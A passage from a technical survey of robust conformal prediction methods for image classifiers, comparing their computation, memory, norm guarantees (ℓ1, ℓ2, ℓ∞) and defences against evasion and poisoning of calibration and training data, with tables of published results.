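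VRCP-C has to repeat its verifier runs whenever the model changes, so whether it needs less computation than VRCP-I depends on the number of test inputs between recalibrations. A defender who retrains the model every week and receives 2,000 inputs a week needs less computation with VRCP-I.

Some changes require no new runs. A different target coverage only changes the rank of the threshold, so VRCP-C can reuse its bounds. If the defender replaces some calibration examples, only the new ones need a verifier run. For a new radius, VRCP-C must bound every example again, but RSCP, BinCP, RCP1 and lip-rcp only have to re-evaluate a formula, as long as the noise and the model stay the same.

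Response time can matter more than total computation. With VRCP-I, every user waits for the verifier, while VRCP-C runs it in advance, during calibration. A system that has to answer quickly may therefore need VRCP-C even if it handles only a few hundred inputs. VRCP-C also leaves time for a slower verifier with tighter bounds. Coverage audits also add no computation at inference, since an audit with 5,000 examples needs only a single batch of 5,000 verifier runs.

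Verifier time also grows faster with network size than model run time does. According to Massena and colleagues, it grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers. Depth has this effect because CROWN has to find the range of the weighted sums in every layer, working back through all the earlier layers each time. Going from 10 layers to 20 raises the number of these steps back from 45 to 190, while the time for an ordinary model run only doubles.

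### How many noisy copies a smoothing method needs

BinCP reduces computation mainly by using fewer copies of each input. The abstract of *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* compares about 10,000 copies per input for earlier methods with 150 for BinCP on CIFAR-10, a 67-fold reduction. Its limitations section gives a reduction from 2,000 to 150, or about 13-fold. The second figure is the better comparison with CAS, since the paper finds that CAS's sets grow significantly only when it uses fewer than about 2,000 copies. RSCP+ with PTT had already produced useful sets on CIFAR-10 with 256 copies, though at a fairly small radius.

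BinCP also returns every label if it uses too few noisy copies. With 1,000 calibration examples, ten classes and a total permitted error of 0.001, it divides this error among 1,010 confidence limits, which leaves about one in a million for each. Even when a label fits so poorly that none of its noisy copies pass, BinCP has to allow for the possibility that some would have passed in a larger sample. The table compares the upper limit on that label's true passing share with the share a label needs to enter the robust set, for p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5.

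| Noisy copies | Upper limit when no copy passes | Share needed to enter the set |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| 80 | 15.9% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 12.9% | 19.6% |
| 150 | 8.8% | 22.9% |

With 60 copies, the upper limit exceeds the required share, so even a label with no passing copies enters the set, which makes the set trivial. With 80 copies, BinCP can exclude a label only if none of its copies pass. With more copies, it can also exclude labels with a few passing copies. The required share rises in the last column because the threshold also comes from estimates, which become more precise with more copies.

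Experiments show a similar minimum. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports that recent smoothing methods return uninformative sets with about 64 copies or fewer. When Massena and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on CIFAR-10 with 64 copies, the prediction set for every test image contained all ten labels.

The number of classes has only a small effect on the minimum number of copies. With 200 calibration examples, going from ten classes to a thousand raises the number needed for a given upper limit by about 14%. The BinCP paper attributes the larger sets on ImageNet to the division of the error among many classes. The size of ImageNet's label set may contribute more, because when the limits are too loose to exclude poor labels, a dataset with a thousand classes has more of them to include.

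RCP1 needs one copy at any radius, so *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* also reports how many copies BinCP needs to match RCP1's set size. The introduction gives a range of 70 to 110, but the detailed CIFAR-10 results show a wider one. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, 70 copies were enough, but with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.06, BinCP still had not matched RCP1 at 200.

### Measured run times

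In their CIFAR-10 timing experiment, Massena and colleagues found that lip-rcp had negligible overhead compared with ordinary conformal prediction. They ran all their experiments on a machine with two NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs. In two further tests, CAS with 1,024 copies took 2,615 seconds per run on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 seconds for lip-rcp, and 7.92 seconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 0.012 seconds for lip-rcp.

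These ratios, about 260 and 660, are smaller than the 1,024 expected from the number of model runs. Tasks such as loading data take the same time regardless of the number of copies, so they make up a larger share of a fast method's total. The ImageNet comparison also used a different network for each method, while the CIFAR-10 comparison used one shared network and so better isolates the effect of the method.

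*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* reports RCP1's run times on a single NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU. The main pipeline denoises each image with a diffusion model, then classifies it with a vision transformer. For ImageNet, the two networks have 857 million parameters in total. The table shows the times for 1,000 images. The last row is derived from the paper's total for a ResNet, a much smaller classifier, which took 2 hours 52 minutes to process 50,000 images with 1,000 copies each.

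| Pipeline | 1 copy | 64 copies | 128 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model and transformer | 1 s | 1 min 9 s | 2 min 19 s | 4 min 39 s |
| ImageNet, diffusion model and transformer | 33 s | 35 min 30 s | 71 min | 142 min |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.2 s | 13 s | 26 s | 53 s |

For 5,000 ImageNet images, the paper compares 2 minutes 46 seconds for RCP1 with about 5 hours 55 minutes for BinCP with 128 copies. Both times, like the second row of the table, match the rate from a single run of 5,000 images with 300 copies each, which took 13 hours 52 minutes. The ratio of 128 is therefore assumed in the calculation, not measured separately. The assumption is reasonable for a large batch of images, because the GPU is busy in either case. For a single image processed alone, the GPU may be able to run many copies in parallel, so the wait could grow by much less than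 128 times.

Going by the ResNet row, BinCP with the ResNet at 128 copies is slightly faster than RCP1 with the large ImageNet pipeline, because one pass through that pipeline takes 33 milliseconds, as long as about 160 passes through the ResNet. The paper claims that RCP1 with the large pipeline has considerably less overhead than BinCP with a ResNet. This holds if BinCP uses many hundreds of copies, but BinCP's advantage is that it can work with fewer.

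Run times from different papers are hard to compare. CAS took 7.92 seconds for 1,024 copies, or 7.7 milliseconds per copy, while a pass through a ResNet took 0.2 milliseconds on the H100. Computing CAS's bounds could explain part of the gap, but lip-rcp's single pass was also slow in comparison, at 12 milliseconds. Slower GPUs and less efficient batching therefore likely explain much of the gap.

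With 4,750 calibration images and the large ImageNet pipeline, each recalibration on the H100 would take about 6.6 hours for BinCP with 150 copies and under three minutes for RCP1. RCP1 needs more labelled images at large radii, but each one adds only 33 milliseconds of computation, so the expense is in labelling them.

### Memory

Smoothing methods need n_mc times as much memory as a single model run, according to both Massena and colleagues and the RCP1 paper, which is true if all the copies go through the model in one batch. A defender can also process them in small batches and keep only running totals. At inference, BinCP needs only one counter per label, to record how many copies passed, while CAS needs one for each combination of label and cut-off. Memory use then hardly depends on the number of copies, but the user waits longer because the copies no longer all run in parallel.

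A verifier such as CROWN uses most of its memory to store the coefficients that link one layer's weighted sums to the values in an earlier layer. A layer with 64 channels at CIFAR resolution contains 65,536 values. Linking it to another layer of the same size takes about 4.3 billion coefficients of four bytes each, or 17 gigabytes for one image. Software can reduce this by exploiting the structure of convolutions, in which each value depends on only a small part of the previous layer. Even so, the example suggests why CROWN ran out of memory on a CIFAR-10 network with 10.7 million parameters, using cards with 24 gigabytes each.

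### The training cost of Lipschitz networks

The two "fast" columns in the comparison by Massena and colleagues cover calibration and inference but not training, where lip-rcp adds the most computation. Keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1 requires extra calculations on the weights at every training step. They measured this overhead by replacing the standard layers of a small network (two convolutional layers and one linear layer) with constrained ones and training it on random data in the shape of CIFAR images. Training took 20.31% longer with batches of 1,024 images and 10.26% longer with 2,048. The overhead was 9.6% for the larger network they used on TinyImageNet.

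The overhead halves when the batch size doubles because the extra calculations involve only the weights, so they take the same time per step for any number of images. With smaller batches of 256 images, the small network would take about 80% longer to train, if the time for the rest of the step shrinks in proportion to the batch size. The range of 10% to 20% therefore applies to fairly large batches. A network with more computation per image would have a lower overhead at the same batch size.

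These percentages understate the computation needed by a defender who already has a good classifier, because switching to lip-rcp means training a new network from scratch. Massena and colleagues trained theirs for 130 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, 220 on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet. Smoothing methods can also involve training that the percentages leave out, if the defender retrains the classifier on noisy images or uses RCT.

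The extra training for lip-rcp happens once per model, and the exported network usually runs as fast as an unconstrained one of the same design. A service that handles millions of inputs will soon recover the extra training time if the alternative is a hundred or more model runs per input. RCP1 also needs one run per input, so lip-rcp saves no inference time over it to offset the longer training.

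## Coverage of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations

Most robust conformal methods guarantee coverage for perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. A simple inequality always converts this guarantee to ℓ1 or ℓ∞, but for ℓ∞ attacks on a large photograph the conversion divides the guaranteed radius by almost 400. A defender who expects an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attack can instead choose a method that bounds that norm directly.

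### What each norm allows on an image

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rescaling these values to between 0 and 1 makes one level 1/255, or about 0.004, so a radius of 0.25 is about 64 levels.

At this radius, an ℓ1 attacker can change 64 numbers by one level each. An ℓ2 attacker can change about 4,000 numbers by one level each, which is more than a CIFAR image contains, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change every number by 64 levels. Useful radii are therefore much smaller for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2.

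### Converting one norm into another

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, because squaring the sum of the absolute changes gives the sum of the squared changes plus nonnegative cross terms. An ℓ2 guarantee at radius r therefore covers every ℓ1 attack of radius r.

For ℓ∞, suppose the input has d numbers and each changes by at most r. The squared changes add up to at most d·r², so the ℓ2 length is at most r√d. An attacker who changes every number by exactly r reaches this length, so no smaller ℓ2 radius is sufficient. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives the ℓ∞ radius it covers:

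| Input | d | √d | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.25 | 1.15/255 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.03 | 0.14/255 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 0.25 | 0.16/255 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 388 | 0.03 | 0.02/255 |

An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file cannot change a pixel value by less than one level. If the model receives the file's values directly, only the first row gives a useful ℓ∞ guarantee against this attacker. The other three rows cover only the unaltered image. They matter only if the attacker can make finer changes, for example by passing decimal numbers directly to the model.

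Larger ℓ∞ radii quickly become impractical. On CIFAR-10, covering changes of up to eight intensity levels (8/255) per pixel channel requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At that radius, with σ = 0.5 and a 90% coverage target, RCP1 would need about a million calibration examples to avoid returning every label.

How much the conversion loses depends on the method. With Gaussian smoothing it loses nothing, because the bound depends only on the ℓ2 distance between the two clouds of noisy copies. ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attackers can both reach the edge of the enclosing ℓ2 ball, so they have the same worst case as an ℓ2 attacker. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* uses one formula for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The small ℓ∞ radii are a limitation of the noise itself. Massena and colleagues cite theoretical work indicating that smoothing certifies much smaller radii when inputs have many dimensions.

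When a bound uses the network's weights, converting it from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ or ℓ1 can make it looser than necessary. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of four inputs. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius r can change it by up to r times the sum of the absolute weights, an ℓ2 attacker by up to r times the ℓ2 length of the weights, and an ℓ1 attacker by up to r times the largest absolute weight. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have an ℓ2 length of 1, so conversion gives both the same ℓ∞ bound, r√4 = 2r, and the same ℓ1 bound, r. The ℓ∞ bound is exact for the equal weights but twice as large as necessary for the single weight, and the reverse is true of the ℓ1 bound.

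### VRCP's tests by norm

VRCP avoids this loss because its proofs hold for any norm the verifier supports. Jeary and colleagues tested ℓ2 attacks with radii of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They also tested ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and the three simulated games. Coverage stayed above the 90% target in every test.

CIFAR-10 is the only data set on which they tried both norms:

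| Attack | Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, radius 0.03 | Ordinary | 87.8% | 1.72 |
| | VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.45 |
| | VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.02 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.001 | Ordinary | 87.2% | 1.74 |
| | VRCP-I | 94.7% | 2.26 |
| | VRCP-C | 93.1% | 2.34 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks lowered ordinary coverage by about the same amount, but VRCP's sets for ℓ∞ were only about half as large as its sets for ℓ2 at radius 0.03. To get the ℓ∞ guarantee by conversion, VRCP would need an ℓ2 radius of 0.055, which would make the ℓ2 sets even larger, so the direct ℓ∞ bound clearly gives smaller sets here.

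The likely reason is that CROWN finds the range of each weighted sum in the early convolutional layers separately. A sum over a 3 × 3 filter and three colours uses only 27 numbers, and an ℓ2 attack could concentrate its whole radius of 0.03 on them. The ranges must therefore cover this case in every part of the image, although no single attack could do it everywhere at once. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001, the change in those 27 numbers has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 0.005, so the ranges are at least five times narrower and later layers accumulate less error.

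An ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a brightness level, however, so this test is also weak evidence about attacks through ordinary image files. A smoothing method can cover the same radius by conversion. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, RCP1 returned 2.16 labels on average at an ℓ2 radius of 0.06 on CIFAR-10, slightly fewer than VRCP-I's 2.26. RCP1 had the advantage of a larger, noise-trained network and clean test images, and the gap is smaller than the variation between its runs. Still, the result shows that conversion can be competitive on small images at small radii.

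Jeary and colleagues prove theorems that cover ℓ1 perturbations, but they ran no ℓ1 experiment. Their conclusion nevertheless lists ℓ1 among the attacks on which experiments demonstrated valid coverage.

### Laplace and uniform noise for ℓ1

A smoothing method can also target ℓ1 directly if the defender replaces Gaussian noise with noise better suited to that norm. BinCP and RCP1 work easily with other kinds of noise because they require only a bound on how much an attacker can change the probability of a yes-or-no event.

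The Laplace noise on each number has a density proportional to e^(−|z|/λ), where λ sets its spread. The limit for an ℓ1 attack follows in three steps.

1. If the attacker moves one number by δ, the density of any noisy value changes by a factor of at most e^(|δ|/λ).
2. The noise on different numbers is independent, so the factors multiply and the absolute changes in the exponent add up. The total factor is at most e^(r/λ).
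3. The probability of any event is a sum of densities, so it too can grow by a factor of at most e^(r/λ).

The appendix of *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* prints this factor as 2^(r/λ). Its derivation integrates 1/u, which gives a natural logarithm, so the base should be e. Because 2^(r/λ) is smaller, it would understate how much an attack can raise the miss rate. If the permitted miss rate is 10% and r/λ = 0.71, RCP1 should calibrate for a miss rate of 10%/e^0.71 = 4.9%. With base 2 it would calibrate for 6.1%, and an attacker could raise that to 12.4%.

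Uniform noise spreads each number in an input evenly over an interval of length 2λ, so the noisy copies fill a box. An attack shifts this box. Changing one number by δ moves a share |δ|/(2λ) of the box outside the original box. An ℓ1 attack changes the numbers by at most r in total, so it can lower the probability of any event by at most r/(2λ). *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* gives this reduction as 1/(2λ), which is correct only for r = 1.

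The table compares the three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, for an ℓ1 radius of 0.25. This makes λ about 0.354 for Laplace noise and 0.866 for uniform noise. BinCP starts from a required share of 60%, and RCP1 has a target of 90%.

| Noise | Share of copies BinCP requires | Calibration level RCP1 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40.3% | 96.3% |
| Laplace | 30.8% | 95.1% |
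| Uniform | 45.6% | 104.4% (impossible) |

Uniform noise works best for BinCP, which excludes more labels when the required share is high, while Laplace noise works best for RCP1, which benefits from a low calibration level. They differ because BinCP uses probabilities near one half and RCP1 uses probabilities near 1. Under uniform noise, even a label that passes on every noisy copy can lose a share r/(2λ), so RCP1 cannot guarantee more than 1 − r/(2λ) coverage and has to return every label.

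*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* tests BinCP and RCP1 for ℓ1 with uniform noise between about −0.58 and 0.58, and presents the result as evidence that the method works similarly for any noise and threat model. But with that noise and a 90% target, RCP1's calibration level reaches 100% at a radius of about 0.115, and its sets must be trivial at any larger radius. The paper plots the bound for Laplace noise but reports no experiment with it, even though Laplace noise appears to suit RCP1 better.

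BinCP can also avoid sampling for ℓ1. It uses a technique from Levine and Feizi that cuts the brightness scale at points spaced 2λ apart and replaces each number with the midpoint of its interval. An attack changes the noisy copy only if a cut falls between the clean and the altered value of some number. This again has probability at most r/(2λ), even if one random draw sets the cuts for every number in the image. With 256 brightness levels, only finitely many cut positions matter (about 128 for λ = 0.25), so the defender can run the model on the noisy copy from each one and compute the exact share that passes.

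The exact share needs no Clopper–Pearson margin, and the defender need not keep any noise secret. On CIFAR-10, this version of BinCP gave significantly smaller sets than Gaussian noise did at every ℓ1 radius tested. The better bound and the missing margin probably both contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Sparse noise for binary data

Some datasets have binary features. In Cora-ML, a citation network of scientific papers, each feature is 1 if the paper contains a particular word and 0 otherwise, and the task is to predict the paper's subject. Converting an ℓ2 guarantee helps little here, because flipping k bits moves the input an ℓ2 distance of √k, so even one flip moves it by 1.

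CAS and BinCP instead use noise that flips bits at random, with different probabilities for zeros and ones. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* flips zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with probability 0.6. Zeros need a low rate because they far outnumber ones. If a paper uses 20 words from a vocabulary of 3,000, this noise removes about 12 of its words and adds about 30. Flipping 10% of the zeros would add almost 300, obscuring the roughly 8 original words that remain.

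The attacker may add up to r_a ones and delete up to r_d. Because these limits can differ, the first step of the proof for bounds at inference, which relied on a symmetric distance, has to change. If the attacker added one word and deleted three, getting back to the clean input requires deleting one and adding three. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore swap the two limits when they bound the score of a received input.

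To calculate the bound, the defender groups the possible noisy copies by how much more likely each is under the attacked input than under the clean one. Suppose the attacker deletes a word that appears in 40% of the clean input's noisy copies but only 1% of the attacked input's. If 90% of the clean input's noisy copies pass BinCP's cut-off, the worst case is that these include every copy with the word, because the attack makes such copies rare.

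1. The copies with the word contribute 40 percentage points before the attack and only 1 afterwards.
2. The remaining 50 points come from copies without the word, which make up 60% of the clean copies and 99% of the attacked ones. They contribute 50 × 99/60 = 82.5 points afterwards.
3. At least 83.5% of the attacked copies therefore pass.

If the share starts at 60% instead of 90%, the same deletion could reduce it to 34%. This explains why the BinCP experiments use a required share of 90% on Cora-ML but 60% on images. Adding a word can reduce the share more than deleting one. A single addition can lower it from 90% to 54.5%, about as far as three deletions can (55.1%).

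The Cora-ML tests are weak evidence of robustness in practice because the test papers were already in the citation graph during training. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* acknowledges that a model could achieve perfect robustness in this setting by memorising the clean data. The results can still be used to compare CAS and BinCP, but defining a realistic threat model for graphs remains an open problem.

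### An ℓ∞ version of lip-rcp

The lip-rcp bound multiplies the radius by the network's Lipschitz constant, and the argument holds for any norm if the constant and the radius use the same one. Massena and colleagues define robust coverage without fixing a norm, but they build their networks for ℓ2.

Such a network can cover ℓ∞ perturbations by converting the ℓ∞ radius to an ℓ2 radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of one brightness level converts to an ℓ2 radius of 0.217. With T = 0.1 and the usual threshold of 0.82, the method would then accept labels with scores up to 0.976, compared with 0.860 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.03. The sets would exclude only labels that are very unlikely under the model, though they would not necessarily be trivial.

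A network with an ℓ∞ constant of 1 would avoid the factor √d. A linear layer's ℓ∞ constant is the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix, so training would have to keep each of these sums at or below 1. The existing ℓ2 networks do not meet this condition. A 45-degree rotation preserves ℓ2 distances, but its rows, (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), each have an absolute sum of 1.41.

The new constraint could reduce accuracy because it prevents the network from adding up many faint differences into a strong signal. If each input to a layer differs by at most 0.1 between two images, each output also differs by at most 0.1. An ℓ∞ version of lip-rcp is possible in principle, but Massena and colleagues did not test such a network, so there are no measured set sizes for it.

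### The disagreement over norms

Jeary and colleagues describe the earlier smoothing methods as limited to ℓ2, but Massena and colleagues' table lists those methods as covering ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and lip-rcp as covering neither. Neither source distinguishes bounds derived directly for a norm from bounds converted from another norm.

Every method with an ℓ2 guarantee, including lip-rcp, should be marked "yes" if converting that guarantee to other norms counts. If only published direct bounds count, Jeary and colleagues are right to mark RSCP and RSCP+ "no". Zargarbashi and colleagues also list the restriction to ℓ2 as a limitation of RSCP. They mention that CAS could handle ℓ1 by using uniform noise, but do not test this.

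The table would be partly justified if its criterion were whether a method can switch norms without replacing the network. A smoothing method can do so by changing its noise, though retraining on the new noise usually helps, whereas lip-rcp needs a new network. But this favours smoothing only for ℓ1. Uniform noise is far worse than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞, because an attack that shifts all 3,072 input values leaves almost no overlap between the boxes of noise around the clean and attacked inputs. For ℓ∞, RSCP and CAS offer only the same conversion as lip-rcp.

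In the table below, "tested" means a published experiment built prediction sets for that kind of perturbation, "direct" means a bound exists but has not been tested this way, and "converted" means the guarantee follows only from the ℓ2 guarantee.

| Method | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Added and deleted bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | converted | tested | converted | tested, in an extension by Zargarbashi and colleagues |
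| RSCP+ | converted | tested | converted | converted |
| CAS | direct | tested | converted | tested |
| BinCP | tested | tested | converted | tested |
| RCP1 | tested | tested | converted | direct |
| VRCP | direct | tested | tested | converted |
| lip-rcp | converted | tested | converted | converted |

VRCP is the only method with a tested direct bound for ℓ∞, but it needs a small network. An ℓ2 guarantee can be converted to cover ℓ∞ perturbations, but on a 224 × 224 image, covering a change of even one brightness level takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, about six times the 0.25 used in many of the smoothing experiments.

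## Poisoned calibration and training data

An attacker who can reach the defender's own data does not need to touch the test inputs. Four kinds of attack are possible:

- altering the features of calibration examples, so that their scores fall and lower the threshold q
- flipping calibration labels, with the same aim
- altering the training data, which changes the model and with it every score
- altering either data set so that the prediction sets grow, which leaves coverage intact but makes the sets less useful.

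*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) cites *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that poisoning can make prediction sets overly large or empty. A defender may therefore have to guard against both attacks that enlarge the sets and attacks that shrink them.

### Raising the threshold by k ranks

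One simple defence works against both attacks that lower the threshold through the calibration data. It assumes only that the attacker changed at most k of the n calibration scores. For example, n could be 1,000, with α = 0.1 and k = 10.

1. On the clean data, the threshold has rank 901, so at least 100 scores are at or above it.
2. The attacker changed at most 10 of these, so at least 90 of the received scores are still at or above the clean threshold.
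3. The 90 highest received scores have ranks 911 to 1,000. All of them are at least as high as the clean threshold, so the defender can safely use the score at rank 911.

Each prediction set then contains the set that clean calibration would have given, so coverage is at least 90%. If nobody attacked, coverage is 911/1,001, or 91.0%. Protecting against ten altered examples therefore raises coverage one percentage point more than necessary and makes the sets somewhat larger.

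The argument depends only on how many scores change, so it works with any score and for changes of any size to features or labels. It also needs no correction for estimation error when the defender estimates scores from noisy copies, because the estimate is itself a valid score. But k must be the number of changed scores, which can exceed the number of changed examples. In a citation graph, for example, altering one paper can also change its neighbours' scores.

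The same shift is enough if the attacker adds or deletes k examples. If the attacker deletes the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 examples, the ordinary rank for the remaining 990 is 892, but the clean threshold is at rank 901, nine ranks higher. If the attacker adds ten low-scoring examples, the ordinary rank for 1,010 examples is 910 and the clean threshold is at rank 911, one rank higher. Replacing the ten highest-scoring examples with low-scoring ones combines both effects and requires the full shift of ten ranks.

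Like the radius r, k is an assumption about the attacker. A defender who distrusts one annotator could set k to the number of calibration examples that person labelled. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the defence works up to k = 99. At k = 100 the required rank exceeds 1,000, so the defender has to return every label.

A counting argument also bounds the effect of attacks that enlarge the sets. If the attacker moves ten low scores to the top of the list, the score at rank 911 is the one ranked 921 in the clean data, so coverage rises to 92.0% and the sets grow only a little. To set the threshold at will, the attacker must fill every rank from the threshold upwards, which takes 100 forged scores against the ordinary threshold and 90 against the raised one. The sets may then contain every label. Raising the threshold to protect coverage against more forged scores therefore makes the sets slightly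 easier to inflate.

### CAS: limiting how far each example can move

The rank shift accounts for arbitrary changes to k examples. An attacker who must keep the changes inconspicuous may only be able to move each example within a radius r, and the defender can then use a lower threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues compute it by maximising the threshold over every data set that differs from the received one in at most k examples, each by at most r. The clean data set is one of these, so the result is at least as high as the threshold the clean data would give.

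Searching over all possible images is impractical, so CAS replaces each image with the range its score can take, using the same smoothing bounds as for evasion. This gives a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Two yes-or-no variables for each calibration example record whether the attacker changed it and which side of the threshold it is on. A standard solver takes a few minutes. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave faster algorithms to future work.

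A direct count gives the same answer. With 1,000 examples, the clean threshold can be as high as t only if at least 100 clean scores could be t or higher. The defender counts the received scores that are at least t, then adds the examples below t whose upper bounds reach t, up to a maximum of k. The highest t for which the total reaches 100 is the threshold. For example:

| Candidate t | Received scores at or above t | Further examples whose bound reaches t | Total for k = 10 | Total for k = 30 |
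|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 85 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 0.84 | 93 | 33 | 103 | 123 |

The clean threshold could have been 0.84 but not 0.86 for k = 10, and it could have been 0.86 for k = 30. Only the received scores and their upper bounds are worth trying, so 1,000 examples give at most 2,000 candidates.

This threshold is never higher than the one from the rank shift, because it accounts for an additional limit. The difference matters most when the attacker can change many examples slightly. If the attacker can change all 1,000 examples, the rank shift returns every label, but CAS raises each calibration score only to its upper bound, as in the calibration form of the evasion defence.

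Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with calibration sets of 100 to 150 images and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives the results with their correction for the finite number of copies, except for the last column, which gives the set size without it.

| Radius | Altered examples | Coverage | Average set size | Set size, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.6% | 1.84 | 1.83 |
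| 0.12 | all | 97.7% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0% | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | all | 99.6% | 7.32 | 4.48 |

With three altered examples, doubling the radius did not enlarge the prediction sets, so the limit on the number of altered examples seems to have determined the threshold. In calibration sets of this size, a shift of three ranks changes coverage by two to three percentage points. If the target was 90%, the rank shift alone would have worked about as well. When the attacker could alter every example, both the radius and the correction mattered a great deal. The correction needs a Hoeffding margin because the defender has no noisy copies of the clean calibration images. The published formula for this margin divides by the number of calibration examples, which is probably a misprint, since Hoeffding's inequality requires the number of noisy copies.

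Perturbing a few calibration images with projected gradient descent lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction only slightly, but the drop became significant when the attacker could perturb all the calibration images.

### Flipped labels

For label flipping, the optimisation may change the labels of up to k examples. It needs no smoothing because the images stay the same, so the defender can compute every label's score exactly. The direct count works here too, with the highest score among an example's labels as the upper bound on its clean score. For almost every image, the model gives some label a probability near zero, so that label scores near 1. Almost any example could therefore have had a clean score above the threshold, and the result is close to the plain rank shift.

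The experiment on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Flipped labels | Ordinary coverage after the attack | Protected coverage after the attack | Protected coverage on clean data | Protected set size on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

A single flipped label had a visible effect because the calibration sets were small. Protection against one flip made the prediction sets 12% larger, although Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that robustness to a few label flips adds almost nothing to set size. The increase would be much smaller with more data, since with 1,000 calibration examples, moving the threshold by one rank changes coverage by only 0.1 percentage points.

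Only deliberate flips do this much harm. A random wrong label usually fits the image badly, so its score is high and the threshold rises. An attacker picks images that the model misclassifies and replaces the true label with the model's wrong answer, which turns a high score into a low one. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary conformal prediction tolerates random label noise.

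CAS can protect against both poisoning and evasion by using the poisoning threshold with the evasion bounds at inference. It can also account for altered features and flipped labels in a single optimisation. Each defence enlarges the prediction sets, so combining them produces larger sets than using either alone.

### lip-rcp: the same shift for every example

In lip-rcp, an attack within r can change any score by at most the same amount M. This reduces the search for the worst threshold to a comparison of two numbers. If q is the threshold from the received data, the clean threshold can't be higher than

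- the received score k ranks above q, because the attacker changed at most k examples
- q + M, because no score moved by more than M.

The exact worst case is the smaller of q + M and the score k ranks above q. Suppose q is 0.82 and M is 0.05, so q + M is 0.87. If the score 10 ranks above q is 0.835 and the score 50 ranks above q is 0.91, the defender should use 0.835 for k = 10 and 0.87 for k = 50.

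Massena and colleagues compute the shift with a short program that moves scores one at a time. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 4,750 calibration images, a radius of 0.25 and a network that classified 72.6% of images correctly. The table below gives the averages over ten calibration sets. Its last column is calculated from the ranks alone, without the Lipschitz constant.

| Altered examples | Average set size | Measured coverage | Coverage expected from the rank shift |
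|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | not reported | 90.0% |
| 6 | 2.07 | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 2.19 | 90.9% | 91.1% |

The measured coverage varied by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points between calibration sets, so it is not clearly different from the coverage that the rank shift alone would give. The Lipschitz bound probably contributed little. With T = 0.1, M would be 0.625 at this radius, far more than the likely gap between scores 50 ranks apart. Protection had little downside mainly because 50 examples are only about 1% of the calibration set. The bound would matter if the radius were small and k were large.

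The bound does not help against flipped labels, because a new label can change the score by any amount. Massena and colleagues handle that case with the label defence from CAS, which needs only the scores. The rank shift would also work.

### Why training data need a different defence

Poisoned training data do not normally break coverage, since the guarantee holds however bad the model is. However, Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration set can break it by training the model to behave differently on that set. For example, the attacker could add the calibration images to the training data with their correct labels. A network that memorises these images gives their true labels scores near zero, so the threshold falls to almost zero and the prediction sets for new images omit the true labels. The rank shift does not help, because the attack has changed every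 score. Drawing the calibration examples after training prevents this attack.

Poisoning can change the prediction sets for individual inputs even when coverage remains valid. A poisoned model may return eight labels where a clean one returned two, or drop the true label for one input while covering others more often. Scholten and Günnemann therefore seek a guarantee for each prediction set. They call a set coverage reliable if the attacker can't remove a label from it, size reliable if the attacker can't add one, and robust if both hold.

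The threat model counts changed examples, with no limit on how much an image may change. Inserting an example, deleting one or flipping a label counts as one change. Altering an image counts as two, a deletion and an insertion.

### How RPS works

RPS (reliable prediction sets) divides the data so that each example can affect only a small part of the result.

1. The defender splits the training set into k_t parts and trains a separate classifier on each. For images, the sum of the pixel values determines the part. An attacker who inserts an image therefore changes one part and leaves all the others as they were, which would not be true if the position in the file decided.
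2. For each input, every classifier votes for one label.
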